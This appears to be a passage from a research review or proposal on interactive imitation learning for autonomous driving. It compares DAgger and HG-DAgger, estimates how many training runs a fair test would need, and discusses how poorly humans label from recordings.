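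None of the studies above ran this test. Spencer and colleagues came closest when they compared DAgger and HG-DAgger in simulation, but each method collected its own drives. DAgger's learner sometimes crashed and ended the episode early, while HG-DAgger's expert rescued the car and drove it back, so the two datasets differ in their states as well as their labels. The highway experiment used the same takeovers for both methods but added a learned cost, not expert actions.

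The test would be easy to run with a neural expert, which can label any state on request. MetaDrive results varied by about 7 percentage points between random seeds, so an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about eight training runs per policy. The gate should also resemble a person's, since a gate that triggers when the learner's and expert's actions differ leaves little unseen loss to find.

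The result would be harder to interpret with a human expert, because the extra labels would have to come from recordings. In the study by Laskey and colleagues, students reproduced their own actions poorly when labelling from recordings. If the fully labelled policy did no better, that might be because the missing labels don't matter or because the added ones were too poor to help.
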